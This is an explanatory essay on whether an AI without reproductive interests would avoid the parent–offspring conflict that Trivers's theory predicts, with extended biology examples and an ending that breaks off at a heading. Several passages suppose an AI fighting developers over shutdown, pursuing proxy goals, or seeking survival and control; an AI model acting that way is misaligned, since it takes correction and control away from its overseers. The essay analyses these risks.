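# Would an AI without reproductive interests escape the source of parent–offspring conflict?

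## What is the argument that AI would lack a child's built-in conflict with its parents?

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the developers of an AI system to parents and the system to their child. The comparison is about as old as the field. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote of "child machines" that people would build and then educate by reward and punishment. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) traces the idea from Turing to Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures-research group. Glenn compares narrow AI, which is good at a limited range of tasks, to a small child; artificial general intelligence, which would match human experts across a wide range of work, to a teenager; and superintelligence, which would surpass all those experts, to an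 adult. In his comparison, the parents' control shrinks at each stage.

The worry concerns the last stage, because children commonly end up stronger than their parents, and a superintelligent system might end up stronger than all of humanity. Many people who use the comparison still find it hopeful, since most grown children do not turn on the people who raised them. Windows Central reported that Elon Musk pictured a super-genius child who will outsmart you but whom you can still bring up to be honest and decent. Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, suggests looking to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for ways to make a robot's goals match human ones. Mossakowski and Grass want developers to practise "autonomy-supporting parenting", guiding the AI strongly at first and then gradually negotiating the transfer of decisions to it. They admit that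 this is risky but think permanent control is riskier, because it would very probably end in rebellion. Their case rests on analogy, and they say it still needs empirical testing.

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AIs are literally human descendants. He counts as a person's "genes" everything that codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, including culture. People are now building friendship, law, music and much else of their culture into AI, so by his definition AIs inherit human genes. Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, even very different ones, so he considers fear of AI as a rival species an evolutionary mistake.

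Comparing AI to humanity's descendants raises a difficulty, because biologists expect conflict between parents and offspring. Parent–offspring conflict, in the theory Robert Trivers published in 1974, is disagreement, in terms of reproductive success, over how much a parent should invest in one offspring. It arises in loving families as well as unhappy ones. A comparison that carries over a child's affection should carry over this conflict too, and the conflict would matter more with a child that may one day overpower its parents. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care for humans as a mother cares for her baby (Fortune, 2025). Reversing the roles in this way does not remove the difficulty, because mothers are also a party to the conflict.

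A child's affection for its parents may not carry over to AI in any case. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, point out that nearly all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species. Humans came to do so through a particular history of long and demanding childhoods, life in large groups, older children who helped to raise their siblings, and old people who passed on vital knowledge. Under those conditions, people who looked after their parents had a genetic advantage. AI has no such history. This argument seems right, although it shows only that love for parents would not arise in AI the way it did in humans.

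If AI lacks the evolutionary history that made some children care for their parents, it also lacks the history that made children compete with them. Some people argue that this second lack is reassuring.

### Reproductive interests and motives

The argument uses a few terms from evolutionary biology. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when their bearers leave more offspring. For example, if hares with thicker coats survive the winter more often and pass the trait on, later generations of hares have thicker coats. An organism's fitness is the number of gene copies it is expected to contribute to later generations. Other things being equal, a bird expected to raise four chicks to adulthood has higher fitness than one expected to raise two, even if it dies younger.

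Organisms can also spread their genes through relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. Relatedness, or *r*, is the chance, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by descent. It is measured above the average because even strangers have most of their genes in common. A mother passes half of her genes to each child, so *r* between them is 1/2. It is also 1/2 between full siblings, and 1/4 between half-siblings.

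Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, with those effects weighted by relatedness. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sister raise three extra chicks. The gain is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the loss is 1, so helping raises the bird's inclusive fitness.

A reproductive interest is an outcome that would spread an entity's own genes or other heritable information, whether or not the entity wants it. A motive is what an agent actually pursues. For example, a person who uses contraception wants sex, not gene copies. Selection produced the desire for sex because sex led to children for most of human history, but the desire doesn't include the aim of having children and persists when sex no longer leads to them. *A lot of people want kids*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the same difference with sperm and egg banks,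 which have to pay their donors even though someone motivated to spread their genes would gladly pay the bank.

An AI's "motives" here are the outcomes its behaviour consistently works towards, whether or not it has feelings. The theory of parent–offspring conflict concerns reproductive interests, but actual quarrels and harm come from what the parties pursue, so motives and reproductive interests need to be considered separately.

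### How developers make an AI model

A current AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turn input text into an output. Developers first train the network to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in the style of almost any writer. Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant by having it imitate sample answers and by asking people to choose the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score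 may come from human ratings, from a second model that predicts those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. Some developers also work from written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a 20,000-word "constitution" in both supervised learning (the imitation of examples) and reinforcement learning. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss this use in *Scaling Laws*.

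The training objective is the score that a training process uses to adjust an AI model. For text prediction, it is usually the average of log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A confident correct prediction scores close to zero, and the score falls without limit as *p* approaches zero. In reinforcement learning, the objective is roughly the average reward per attempt.

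Neither formula includes the number of copies of the model that will later exist. Training and natural selection both keep changes associated with a higher number, but in natural selection that number is a count of descendants, a measure nobody chose, while in training it is a score that developers defined for their own purposes.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place the argument is short.

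1. Parents and offspring conflict because their reproductive interests are partly separate.
2. A trained AI has no reproductive interests.
3. So the source of parent–offspring conflict is absent between an AI and its developers.
4. So an AI would conflict with its developers less than children do with their parents.

The word "partly" in step 1 reflects the value of *r*. A child shares half of its genes with a parent and half with each full sibling, so its interests overlap with theirs but are not identical.

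Step 2 rests on the account of training above. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay on how to define human values for AI, comes closest to stating it outright, with the claim that an AI "has no separate evolutionary fitness". One could quibble that developers copy a model's weights and build later models from them, so the weights are in a sense heritable and every extra copy is a reproductive interest of the model. By that standard, a recipe that cooks pass around would have reproductive interests too. The argument needs the historical claim that success in getting copied did not shape the model's behaviour in the way that reproductive success shaped the behaviour of animals. That claim is plausible for a model that developers trained once, on objectives like those just described. It is less obviously true of a long series of models, each of which developers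 built from the most popular of the last.

Step 3 follows from the first two because the reproductive interests of two parties can conflict only if both parties have them.

Step 4 is a much larger claim than step 3, because step 3 rules out only one cause of conflict, while step 4 is a prediction about the total conflict from all causes. To get from step 3 to step 4, a defender of the argument has to show that every other cause of conflict between an AI and its developers is weaker than the missing one.

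The defender also has to show that AI has whatever keeps family conflict mild. A child who takes too much from its parents harms siblings who share half of its genes, so beyond some point further taking lowers the child's own inclusive fitness. An AI shares no genes with anyone, so it lacks this restraint as well as the conflict. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that kinship can lead an agent to sacrifice itself for its relatives, but that AIs have no such reason to cooperate with humans by default and so have reason to compete. That inference needs a further premise, since an entity with no interests has no more reason to compete than to cooperate. Hendrycks supplies one by supposing that natural selection will act on AIs themselves, but according to step 2, it does not act on a trained model.

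A smaller problem is that "less" conflict in step 4 could mean fewer disagreements or less harm. Families constantly disagree about food, attention and money, and nearly all of them survive it. An AI that deferred to its developers on almost everything but fought them over being switched off would conflict with them less often than a teenager does with their parents, yet it could do far more harm. People who find the parent comparison reassuring presumably care about harm, so step 4 helps them only if it is true that there would be less harm.

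One can accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 4 for three reasons. First, an AI that learns from human writing could copy human motives, such as the wish to survive, without the reproductive interests that produced them. Second, training could leave an AI with a proxy goal, one that went with a high score during training but differs from what the developers wanted. Third, almost any goal could lead an AI to compete with people for control and resources, because these are useful for most purposes. In the remarks that Fortune reported, Hinton expects smart AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control.

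A fourth reply concerns step 2. AI systems could come under selection for their own spread if those whose behaviour leads to more copying become more common from one generation to the next. As Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, this requires no intention to reproduce.

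## Why do parents and offspring come into conflict?

The argument starts with a claim that the American biologist Robert Trivers made in his 1974 paper "Parent-Offspring Conflict": parents and offspring conflict because their reproductive interests are partly separate. Trivers applied William Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness, then a decade old, to parental care and found that counting gene copies gave different results for the parent and the child.

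Robert Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and lowers the parent's ability to invest in others. Food is the obvious example. In *Troubled sleep*, an article about why babies wake at night, the evolutionary biologist David Haig adds time and attention, since a mother with a baby in her arms is slower to catch a toddler stumbling into danger. Haig treats parent–offspring conflict as a kind of sibling rivalry, in which each child competes for what the parent has to give with its brothers and sisters, including any not yet born.

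### The mother's rule and the pup's rule

Let *B* be the benefit of further care to the present offspring and *C* the loss to the parent's other offspring, both counted in surviving young. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more feed from its mother would raise a seal pup's chance of surviving by 0.30, so *B* = 0.30. The feed would also use up fat the mother needs for later pups, and on average she would raise 0.40 fewer of them, so *C* = 0.40.

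Any one of the mother's genes has a 1/2 chance of being in this pup and the same chance of being in each later pup. The feed therefore adds 1/2 × 0.30 = 0.15 expected copies of the gene through this pup and loses 1/2 × 0.40 = 0.20 through later pups. Because the gain and the loss are both multiplied by 1/2, a gene that makes mothers give such feeds spreads only if *B* is greater than *C*. Here *B* is smaller, so natural selection favours mothers that refuse.

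The count changes for a gene in the pup. The pup certainly carries the gene, so the benefit counts in full, but each later pup carries it only with a chance of *r*, which is 1/2 if they have the same father. Through the feed, the gene gains 0.30 copies and loses 1/2 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the pup should demand the feed that its mother should refuse. In general, the pup gains whenever *B* is greater than *rC*.

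The two rules differ because the mother is equally related to all her pups, while each pup is more closely related to itself than to any sibling. Relatedness also determines when the pup should stop taking feeds. With full siblings, it should refuse a feed worth less than 0.20. If its siblings shared no genes with it, it should take any feed that benefited it at all.

### The zone of conflict

The mother and the pup disagree about a feed when *B* lies between *rC* and *C*, because the feed then passes the pup's test but fails the mother's. For full siblings, this zone of conflict runs from *C*/2 to *C*, or from 0.20 to 0.40 in the example. If each pup has a different father, the pups are half-siblings, *r* is 1/4, and the zone widens to *C*/4 to *C*, or from 0.10 to 0.40. If *r* were 1, as it is among clones, the two tests would be the same and there would be no zone of conflict.

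Outside the zone of conflict, the mother and pup agree. At *B* = 0.50, the feed's benefit exceeds its full cost, so the mother should give it and the pup should take it. At *B* = 0.10, the benefit is less than half the cost, so with full siblings neither should want the feed.

| Benefit to the pup (*B*), with *C* = 0.40 | Mother | Pup with full siblings | Pup with half-siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
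| 0.50 | give | take | take |
| 0.30 | refuse | take | take |
| 0.10 | refuse | decline | neither gains nor loses |

A growing pup may pass through all three rows in turn. A newborn would die without milk, an older pup can catch some of its own food, and a nearly grown one hardly needs its mother. In Trivers's explanation of weaning, mother and young agree on feeding at first and on stopping at the end, but in between the young should try to get milk that the mother should withhold.

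The three values could also belong to three successive feeds. If the first is worth 0.50, the second 0.30 and the third 0.10, and each costs 0.40, the mother does best with one feed and the pup with two. In a chapter of *The Evolution of Parental Care* (2012, edited by Royle, Smiseth and Kölliker), the zoologists Rebecca Kilner and Camilla Hinde describe the general case, in which investment varies smoothly. The mother does best at the level of care where one more unit brings a benefit equal to its cost. The pup does best at a higher level, where the benefit of one more unit has fallen to *r* times the cost.

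This disagreement over the amount depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each feed does the pup less good than the last. Suppose instead that every feed was worth the same to the pup. At 0.50 each, mother and pup would both favour as many feeds as she could give. At 0.30 each, the mother would do best to give none and the pup would do best to take them all, so they would disagree about whether to feed, and no amount in between would be best for either. At 0.10 each, both would favour none.

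Trivers considered a single offspring competing with future siblings, but the same reasoning applies within a litter or a nest. Other things being equal, the mother should share food evenly among young to whom she is equally related, and each of them should try to get more than an even share.

### Must the parents win?

Richard Alexander, an American zoologist, published an objection in the same year. *Parent Offspring Conflict and Manipulation*, a chapter that introduces his paper, describes it as his first general theory of social behaviour and identifies parental manipulation of the young as its new idea. Alexander argued that parents would win any conflict with their offspring. A female pup that takes more than suits her mother will grow up to have pups that inherit the tendency and take too much from her. She will then lose the advantage she gained as a pup, and will also raise fewer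 young in total than a mother whose pups take less. It therefore seems that natural selection could never favour selfishness in the young.

Richard Dawkins replied in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that an animal's best strategy when young can differ from its best strategy as a parent. Selection can favour a seal that demands extra milk as a pup and later refuses it to her own pups.

Alexander's remaining point is that a mother loses young when her own pups demand too much. He counted her surviving young, but whether the gene spreads depends on how many of them carry it. Suppose a mother has one copy of a rare gene that makes pups demand the feed that raises their chance of surviving by 0.30, and she gives in. About half of her pups inherit the gene, and only they demand the feed, so each feed adds 0.30 surviving carriers. It also leaves her with 0.40 fewer later pups, half of which would have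 been carriers, so 0.20 carriers are lost. Overall, she has 0.10 fewer surviving young, as Alexander's argument requires, but 0.10 more that carry the gene, so the gene spreads even though mothers who carry it have smaller families.

In a series of papers from 1978, Geoff Parker and Mark Macnair modelled parent–offspring conflict properly, using population-genetic models, which track how common each version of a gene becomes over the generations. Others built similar models at about the same time. According to Kilner and Hinde, this work gave the theory very robust foundations.

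It did not show that offspring win. Parents are usually bigger and often control the food, and in some species this may be enough for them to win. An unhatched chick, for example, cannot decide how much yolk its mother puts into the egg. But these parents would win through physical power, which varies between species and stages of growth, whereas Alexander thought parents won because of how inheritance works.

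### Interests and behaviour

In a 1995 review of the theory, Charles Godfray separated the "battleground", the range over which the best outcomes for parent and offspring differ, from the resolution, which is how the two come to behave. We can't predict from the battleground alone how loudly a pup will cry or whether its mother will give in.

The same battleground can lead to very different behaviour. In one family of models, developed by Parker and his colleagues, the young waste energy scrambling for food. Parents do best to supply somewhat more than they otherwise would, to avoid the waste, and investment settles between the parents' optimum and the offspring's. In Godfray's model, the parents control the food but can't see how hungry each chick is. Begging itself lowers a chick's fitness, so a chick gains overall from begging hard only when its need is great. The parents can therefore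 use the begging to divide the food at or close to their own optimum.

*Resolution of evolutionary conflicts* (Härdling, Smith and colleagues, 2001) describes a model in which the young end up not begging at all, and the parents provide an amount between their own original optimum and that of the young. Parker and Macnair also found that the conflict may never settle. When parents respond to begging, selection favours young that exaggerate. It then favours parents that ignore begging, then young that ask only for what suits the parent, and then parents that respond again. Nobody knows whether such cycles happen in nature.

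If these models are even roughly right, parents may get what suits them in a noisy nest and compromise in a quiet one. A weaning tantrum is therefore poor evidence of conflict in Trivers's sense. The young animal might be trying to get milk that its mother would do better to withhold, or it might be showing her that it is hungry, which is useful for her to know. Fights between siblings are just as hard to interpret. When food is short, a chick that attacks a weaker nestmate may be serving its mother's interests, because she may raise more young if the brood shrinks early.

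Kilner and Hinde therefore ask for evidence that the best level of investment differs for parents and offspring, and that a shift away from the usual level raises one party's fitness while lowering the other's.

### Tests of the theory

They discuss two studies that looked for these signs in natural populations. In 2005, Wilson and colleagues used long-term records of wild Soay sheep on Scottish islands to show that larger litters increased the number of young a ewe produced over her lifetime, while smaller litters increased the lambs' own lifetime reproduction. In 2009, Janzen and Warner incubated eggs from natural populations of three turtle species. Larger eggs were generally better for the hatchlings than for the mothers, who could lay more eggs if each was smaller. The actual egg size was very close to the mothers' optimum, as one would expect when the offspring have no way to ask for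 more.

Records like these can show that mothers with larger litters have smaller or weaker young, but the cause might be food or weather. The theory requires a genetic trade-off, in which genes that help an animal as offspring make it less able to produce many young as a parent. Kölliker, Boos and colleagues (2015), in *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment*, tested for one by breeding earwigs. An earwig mother guards her eggs, feeds the nymphs that hatch, and lays at most two clutches in her life. The share of her eggs laid in the second clutch indicates how much she held back from the first.

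The team caught about 1,200 earwigs in Italy and bred their descendants in ten separate lines. In each generation of four lines, they bred from the half of the families in which the mother's second clutch was relatively smallest. In four other lines they used the half in which it was relatively largest, and in two control lines the middle half. After six generations and 2,720 mothers, the two kinds of selected line differed in relative second-clutch size by 0.64 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals typically vary.)

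The researchers had selected only on the mothers' clutches, yet the offspring changed too. In the lines with small second clutches, more of the first-clutch eggs hatched and the embryos developed faster. After hatching, more of the nymphs survived their first two weeks, and they gained more weight. These four changes are good evidence for the trade-off. However, the nymphs in these lines were lighter at hatching, and the researchers could not tell whether this counts against it. In the lines with large second clutches, mothers became more likely to eat some of their first eggs.

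A trade-off alone does not prove conflict, because the returns might not diminish. The returns on caring for eggs did diminish. Moving from large to middling second clutches improved hatching and development more than moving from middling to small ones, so the best amount of care should differ for mother and embryo. After hatching, the returns were roughly constant. For weight, the second clutch lost 0.63 units for each unit the nymphs gained. The gain exceeded the loss, so mother and nymphs should agree that she put everything into the first clutch. For survival, the second clutch lost 1.37 units for each unit gained. The gain was between half the loss and the full loss, so they should disagree, but only about whether she lays a second clutch at all.

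These slopes are rough, because the study used standardized measures of hatching, growth and clutch size, and a gain of one standard deviation in weight is not equivalent to one more surviving nymph. The curve for the eggs also compares only three groups. Still, the experiment separates interests from behaviour well. The evidence of conflict was clearer for eggs, which can do very little to influence the mother, than for nymphs, which signal their condition to her with chemicals. Kölliker and colleagues conclude that conflict "is not inevitable". They suspect that it matters less in earwigs, whose nymphs can partly feed themselves, than in birds and mammals whose young depend completely on their parents.

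### Conflict before birth

In mammals, some of the best evidence comes from imprinted genes, which are active only when they come from a particular parent. For most genes, the copies from both parents are active.

In 1989 Haig and Mark Westoby proposed that parent–offspring conflict explains this pattern. Suppose the mother seal has each pup by a different male. A gene that a pup got from its mother has a 1/2 chance of being in each later pup, so it gains from a feed only if *B* is greater than *C*/2, or 0.20. A gene that the pup got from its father has no chance of being in those later pups, so it gains from any feed that helps the pup. At *B* = 0.10, the gene from the father gains as much as the gene from the mother loses. The *r* = 1/4 in the half-sibling rule given earlier is the average of these two chances, 1/2 and 0. Genes from fathers should therefore tend to make offspring take more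 from the mother, and genes from mothers should tend to make them take less.

Two genes in mice fit this prediction closely. *Igf2* codes for a growth factor that helps the embryo extract resources from its mother, and only the father's copy is active. When researchers switched that copy off, the young were born at 60% of normal size, while switching off the mother's copy did not affect their weight. *Igf2r* codes for a receptor that removes the same growth factor, and only the mother's copy is active. Switching it off made newborns 20–30% larger, while switching off the father's copy did not affect their size.

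The match is impressive because the theory predicts which parent's copy of each gene should be active, and the two genes have opposite effects. But birth size is not fitness, so one has to assume that larger young do better and leave the mother with fewer later offspring. Kilner and Hinde also note that the evidence is less clear for some other imprinted genes, so Haig and Westoby's explanation may not apply to all imprinted genes.

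Haig gives a similar account of human pregnancy. After a meal the mother's blood sugar rises, and the more quickly insulin lowers it, the less sugar reaches the foetus. The placenta releases human placental lactogen, a hormone that makes the mother's body respond less to insulin, so her blood sugar stays high for longer. Her body responds by producing still more insulin. Haig interprets this as the result of an evolutionary contest in which selection favoured stronger hormonal signals from the foetus and stronger resistance in the mother. He adds that some mothers of heavy, healthy babies later develop diabetes, while others have healthy babies and suffer no lasting harm.

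This interpretation of known physiology is weaker evidence than the mouse experiments. Still, it would explain why two sets of hormones counteract each other, when a mother and foetus with identical interests could presumably manage with less of both. It is also a case of reproductive interests conflicting without a matching motive, since a foetus does not want its mother's blood sugar in the way that a child wants more food.

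### How canaries settle it

Canaries are useful for studying how parent–offspring conflict ends. The parents carry seed to the nest in their crops and visit fairly seldom, so they have considerable control over how much the chicks get. The chicks of more generous mothers beg harder.

Hinde, Rufus Johnstone and Kilner swapped eggs between nests, so that chicks hatched with parents whose generosity did not match their demands. In their 2010 analysis, 21 pairs each raised one foreign brood and one of their own. Foreign chicks that begged harder than the mother's own chicks did not get much more food, so they wasted energy on begging and grew more slowly.

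The foreign chicks had hatched under their foster parents, so something in the egg must have prepared them for the parents they would normally have had. *Mother knows best* (2010), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, describes it as a message from the mother about the life ahead. In the announcement, Kilner says biologists had commonly assumed that mothers put such substances into eggs to manipulate the chicks for the mothers' own benefit. She thinks the experiment suggests the opposite, because a chick with the wrong message is the one that suffers directly.

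The chick may benefit from the message and still get less than would be best for it. If its mother will not give more than a certain amount, its best option is to beg for about that amount and save its energy. Kilner and Hinde's later chapter therefore describes the same system as maternal control, which presumably keeps feeding close to the mother's optimum, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown this directly. So the canary experiment is evidence about how parents and chicks come to cooperate, but does not by itself establish that their optima differ.

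A later experiment by Estramil, Eens and Müller (2013), *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning*, supports part of this picture. They exchanged whole clutches among 34 canary nests and tested five-day-old chicks after 60 and 90 minutes without food, scoring each second of begging from 0 for none to 4 for a fully stretched neck and upright back. Chicks that begged harder tended to come from more generous parents. This link was clear when the researchers judged generosity by how fast the foster chicks grew, and weaker when they counted feeds.

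But they did not find the harms reported in 2010. Chicks that begged harder than their foster parents' own young grew no worse. Mothers that raised more demanding foster chicks did not invest less in their next clutches, although such mothers had laid fewer eggs in the earlier experiment. It is therefore unclear whether asking for too much carries a penalty. In both experiments, chicks could not get much more than their foster parents were prepared to give.

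*Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni- and biparental care* notes that few studies have found evidence of the conflict in nature, and fewer still can show whether the outcome is closer to the parents' optimum or the offspring's, because both optima are hard to measure.

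## What does the theory predict when shared genes or reproduction are removed?

Family members share genes and have reproductive interests. A trained AI shares no genes with its developers and, if step 2 of the argument is right, has no reproductive interests. These two differences change the theory's predictions in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

### The two jobs of relatedness

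In the seal example, a feed reduces the number of pups the mother has later by *C* = 0.40. The zone of conflict runs from *rC* to *C*, so its width is (1 − *r*)*C*.

The relatedness between mother and pup is less than 1, so they can disagree, but it is also greater than 0, which limits their disagreement.

Among clones, where *r* is 1, the zone disappears, but an individual can still be worse off. A pup should refuse a feed with *B* = 0.30, even though it would improve the pup's chance of survival, because its future clones gain more than it loses.

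If *r* is 0, the zone runs from 0 to 0.40, and the pup should take even a feed that improves its chances by only 0.01. Kinship no longer restrains the pup, but its dependence on its mother might. A pup that still needs milk would starve if she did, so it would do badly to drain her completely before it can feed itself.

A pup with *r* = 0 is indifferent to its siblings' loss rather than hostile to them. It gains from harming them only if the harm leaves more for itself.

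### Body cells and cancer

The cells of an animal's body come close to *r* = 1 because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A liver cell has the same genes as the cells that produce eggs or sperm, but it will leave no descendants itself. Its genes reach the next generation only if the body reproduces, so natural selection can favour a gene that makes a cell die for the good of the body. Such deaths are routine. Human fingers, for example, separate in the womb because the cells between them die.

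Cancer is the exception, and it fits the theory. Cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA, and an error can make a cell divide when it should not. Only that cell and its descendants carry the altered gene, so their relatedness to the normal cells around them is 0 for this gene, even though nearly all their other genes are identical. Cells with the error then multiply, harming the cells without it.

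Cancer cells rarely succeed for long, because a cancer dies with its host unless it is one of the few that spread from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. Selection among cells still favours those that divide faster, even if the body later dies. Even very high relatedness therefore leaves some room for conflict, and bodies also rely on other protections, such as immune cells that kill abnormal cells.

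### Sterile workers

In many ant species the workers never have offspring. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, predicted that these workers would still be in conflict with the queen, their mother, over how much the colony should invest in rearing new queens and how much in rearing males.

The prediction depends on how ants, bees and wasps inherit their genes. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have genes from both parents, but males develop from unfertilised eggs and have genes only from their mother. A male has a single set of genes, so all his sperm are identical. Two sisters with the same father therefore share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, so *r* between them is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A worker's brother has none of her father's genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2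 = 1/4. The queen's relatedness to both her daughters and her sons is 1/2.

Selection still favours workers that rear some brothers, because the more a population invests in females, the scarcer males become and the more matings each male can expect. If females get three times as much investment as males, a unit of food spent on males brings three times the reproductive success of a unit spent on females. For a worker, this exactly offsets her lower relatedness to brothers (3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3), so both uses of food are equally good. For the queen, they are equally good when the population invests the same amount in each sex. Selection on workers therefore favours a 3:1 ratio of investment in females to males, while selection on queens favours 1:1. Between these ratios, the queen's interests conflict with those of her worker daughters, even though the workers will never reproduce.

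The 3:1 figure requires a colony with one queen who mated once, workers who lay no eggs, and random mating in the population. If laying workers produce all the males, the queen and the non-laying workers both do best at 1:1, by Trivers and Hare's calculation. If the queen mated with two males who fathered equal shares of her daughters, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters drops to 1/2 and the workers' best ratio to 2:1.

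Ant species with one queen per colony invest more in females than in males, as we would expect if the workers, who rear the brood, have considerable control. But a rival explanation also predicts this bias, which weakens the evidence for worker control. E. O. Wilson and Martin Nowak, critics of inclusive fitness theory, proposed that colonies produce equal numbers of each sex so that no males go unmated. Because new queens are much heavier than males, equal numbers would mean more investment in females, and the queen and workers would have no conflict over investment.

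Bourke (2015), in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory*, replies that equal numbers would not last. Suppose a new queen takes twice as much food to raise as a male, and each mates once on average. The old queen then gets twice as many matings from the same food by producing males, so selection on queens would favour more males, even if some of them never mate.

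A better test compares colonies within one population. Suppose the population invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. Workers whose mother mated once do best by rearing females, since their relatedness to sisters (3/4) is more than 2.5 times their relatedness to brothers (1/4). If she mated twice, their average relatedness to sisters falls to 1/2, so they do best by rearing males. A queen's relatedness to her sons and daughters is the same in both kinds of colony, so queens have no such reason to specialise. If colonies do specialise in this way, the workers' interests are probably responsible.

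Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, report that 19 of the 25 species or populations studied divided as predicted. They also combined measurements from seven species of ants and bees in which colonies differed in how many males the queen had mated with or in whether a daughter had replaced her. Differences in the workers' relatedness to females and males explained 20.9% of the variation in how colonies divided investment between the sexes. Other causes account for most of the variation, and seven species is a small sample. Still, Bourke cites experiments in which researchers altered the workers' relatedness and the colony's investment shifted in the predicted direction. Wilson and Nowak's explanation does not account for this shift. In some ants, workers also destroy their mother's male brood, which is hard to explain if the queen and workers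 have the same interests.

An organism can therefore have reproductive interests even if it cannot reproduce. A worker has them because genes that affect how workers behave can spread through the queens and males that workers rear.

### The cuckoo in the nest

A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest one by one. The warblers then feed the cuckoo until it is several times their size.

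The chick's relatedness to its nestmates is 0, so their deaths leave it all the food and don't reduce its fitness. Its conflict with the adults is also wider than the earlier calculation for *r* = 0 suggests. That calculation assumed the pup was its mother's own, so the two would agree on a feed that helped the pup more than it harmed her other offspring. A warbler has no genetic stake in the cuckoo, so it should refuse any feed that reduces its own reproduction at all, even one that would save the chick's life.

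The warbler feeds the cuckoo chick even though the two are unrelated. It evolved a tendency to feed whatever begs in its nest, because for most of its ancestors that was their own young. Extreme conflict and devoted care can therefore occur together between unrelated animals.

An *r* of 0 does not always lead to killing, either. The brown-headed cowbird also lays in other birds' nests, but its chick does not throw out its nestmates. It may benefit from having them there, because a larger brood begs more and the parents bring more food. An unrelated chick's behaviour towards its nestmates therefore depends on whether it gains more from their survival or their death.

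### Without reproductive interests

It would be easy to think of an AI as a cuckoo, a stranger in the nest with no kin to restrain it. But the cuckoo chick still has a fitness of its own, and selection shaped it to take food because its ancestors left more young by doing so. A trained AI lacks that history as well. It also differs from a sterile ant, whose behaviour evolved through its effects on the reproduction of relatives. (Whether copies of an AI could play the part of relatives is a separate matter.)

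The difference shows in the weights that the theory gives to each party's gains and losses.

| Case | Weight on its own gain | Weight on the others' loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pup whose siblings are clones | 1 | 1 | takes a feed only if it gains more than they lose |
| Pup with full siblings | 1 | 1/2 | takes a feed if it gains more than half of what they lose |
| Cuckoo chick | 1 | 0 | takes anything that benefits it |
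| Trained AI | none | none | none |

Neither side of the theory's inequality has a value for an AI without reproductive interests, so the theory predicts neither conflict nor care. It gives no reason to expect that the AI will take what it can or that it will hold back.

We can conclude that there will be no conflict only if we also assume that conflict has no other source, and the theory doesn't establish that.

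Conflict can have other sources. Suppose an office has a heater that runs whenever the room is below 24 °C and an air conditioner that runs whenever it is above 18 °C. Between 18 and 24 °C, both run and counteract each other. This range is a zone of conflict, even though the machines have no genes, offspring or feelings. The conflict requires only that they push the same thing towards different values.

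An AI and its developers could be in the same position if the outcomes the AI works towards differ from those the developers want.

### The evolved reasons for caring for parents

Similarly, an AI's lack of kinship with its developers is not enough to show that it will not care for them, since the warbler cares for a chick that is not its kin. Anyone arguing otherwise would also have to show that the AI would not come to care in some other way.

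Yudkowsky and Soares try to do this. The first part of their case rests on the evolutionary conditions already described. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they link these conditions to cooperative breeding, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help raise its young.

Suppose a grown daughter brings food to her mother, and the effort means she raises 0.1 fewer children of her own. If the food lets the mother raise 0.3 more children, who are the daughter's full siblings, a gene for helping gains 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15 copies and loses 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05, so it spreads. It also spreads if an old mother no longer has children but keeps 0.3 more of her daughter's children alive by looking after them or teaching them. If the mother can do neither, the gene loses 0.05 copies and gains nothing. On this account, an old parent in most species can do little for a grown child's fitness, so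 selection doesn't favour caring for it.

None of these gains is available to an AI. Feeding, housing or protecting its developers would not give it more siblings or help its children survive. A specialist might dispute some of Yudkowsky and Soares's broad biological claims, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the details, because an AI without reproductive interests cannot gain fitness from helping anyone.

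The second part of their case addresses the other way care might arise, which is that an AI could pick up human concern for parents from the enormous amount of human writing it learns from. They expect the AI's preferences to be connected to human ones, but in a strange and complicated way. They think that even an AI that cared about its makers might do so in ways its makers would hate, such as keeping people alive against their will. This part is a prediction about training that does not follow from evolutionary theory, so it needs evidence about training.

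### An AI as the mother

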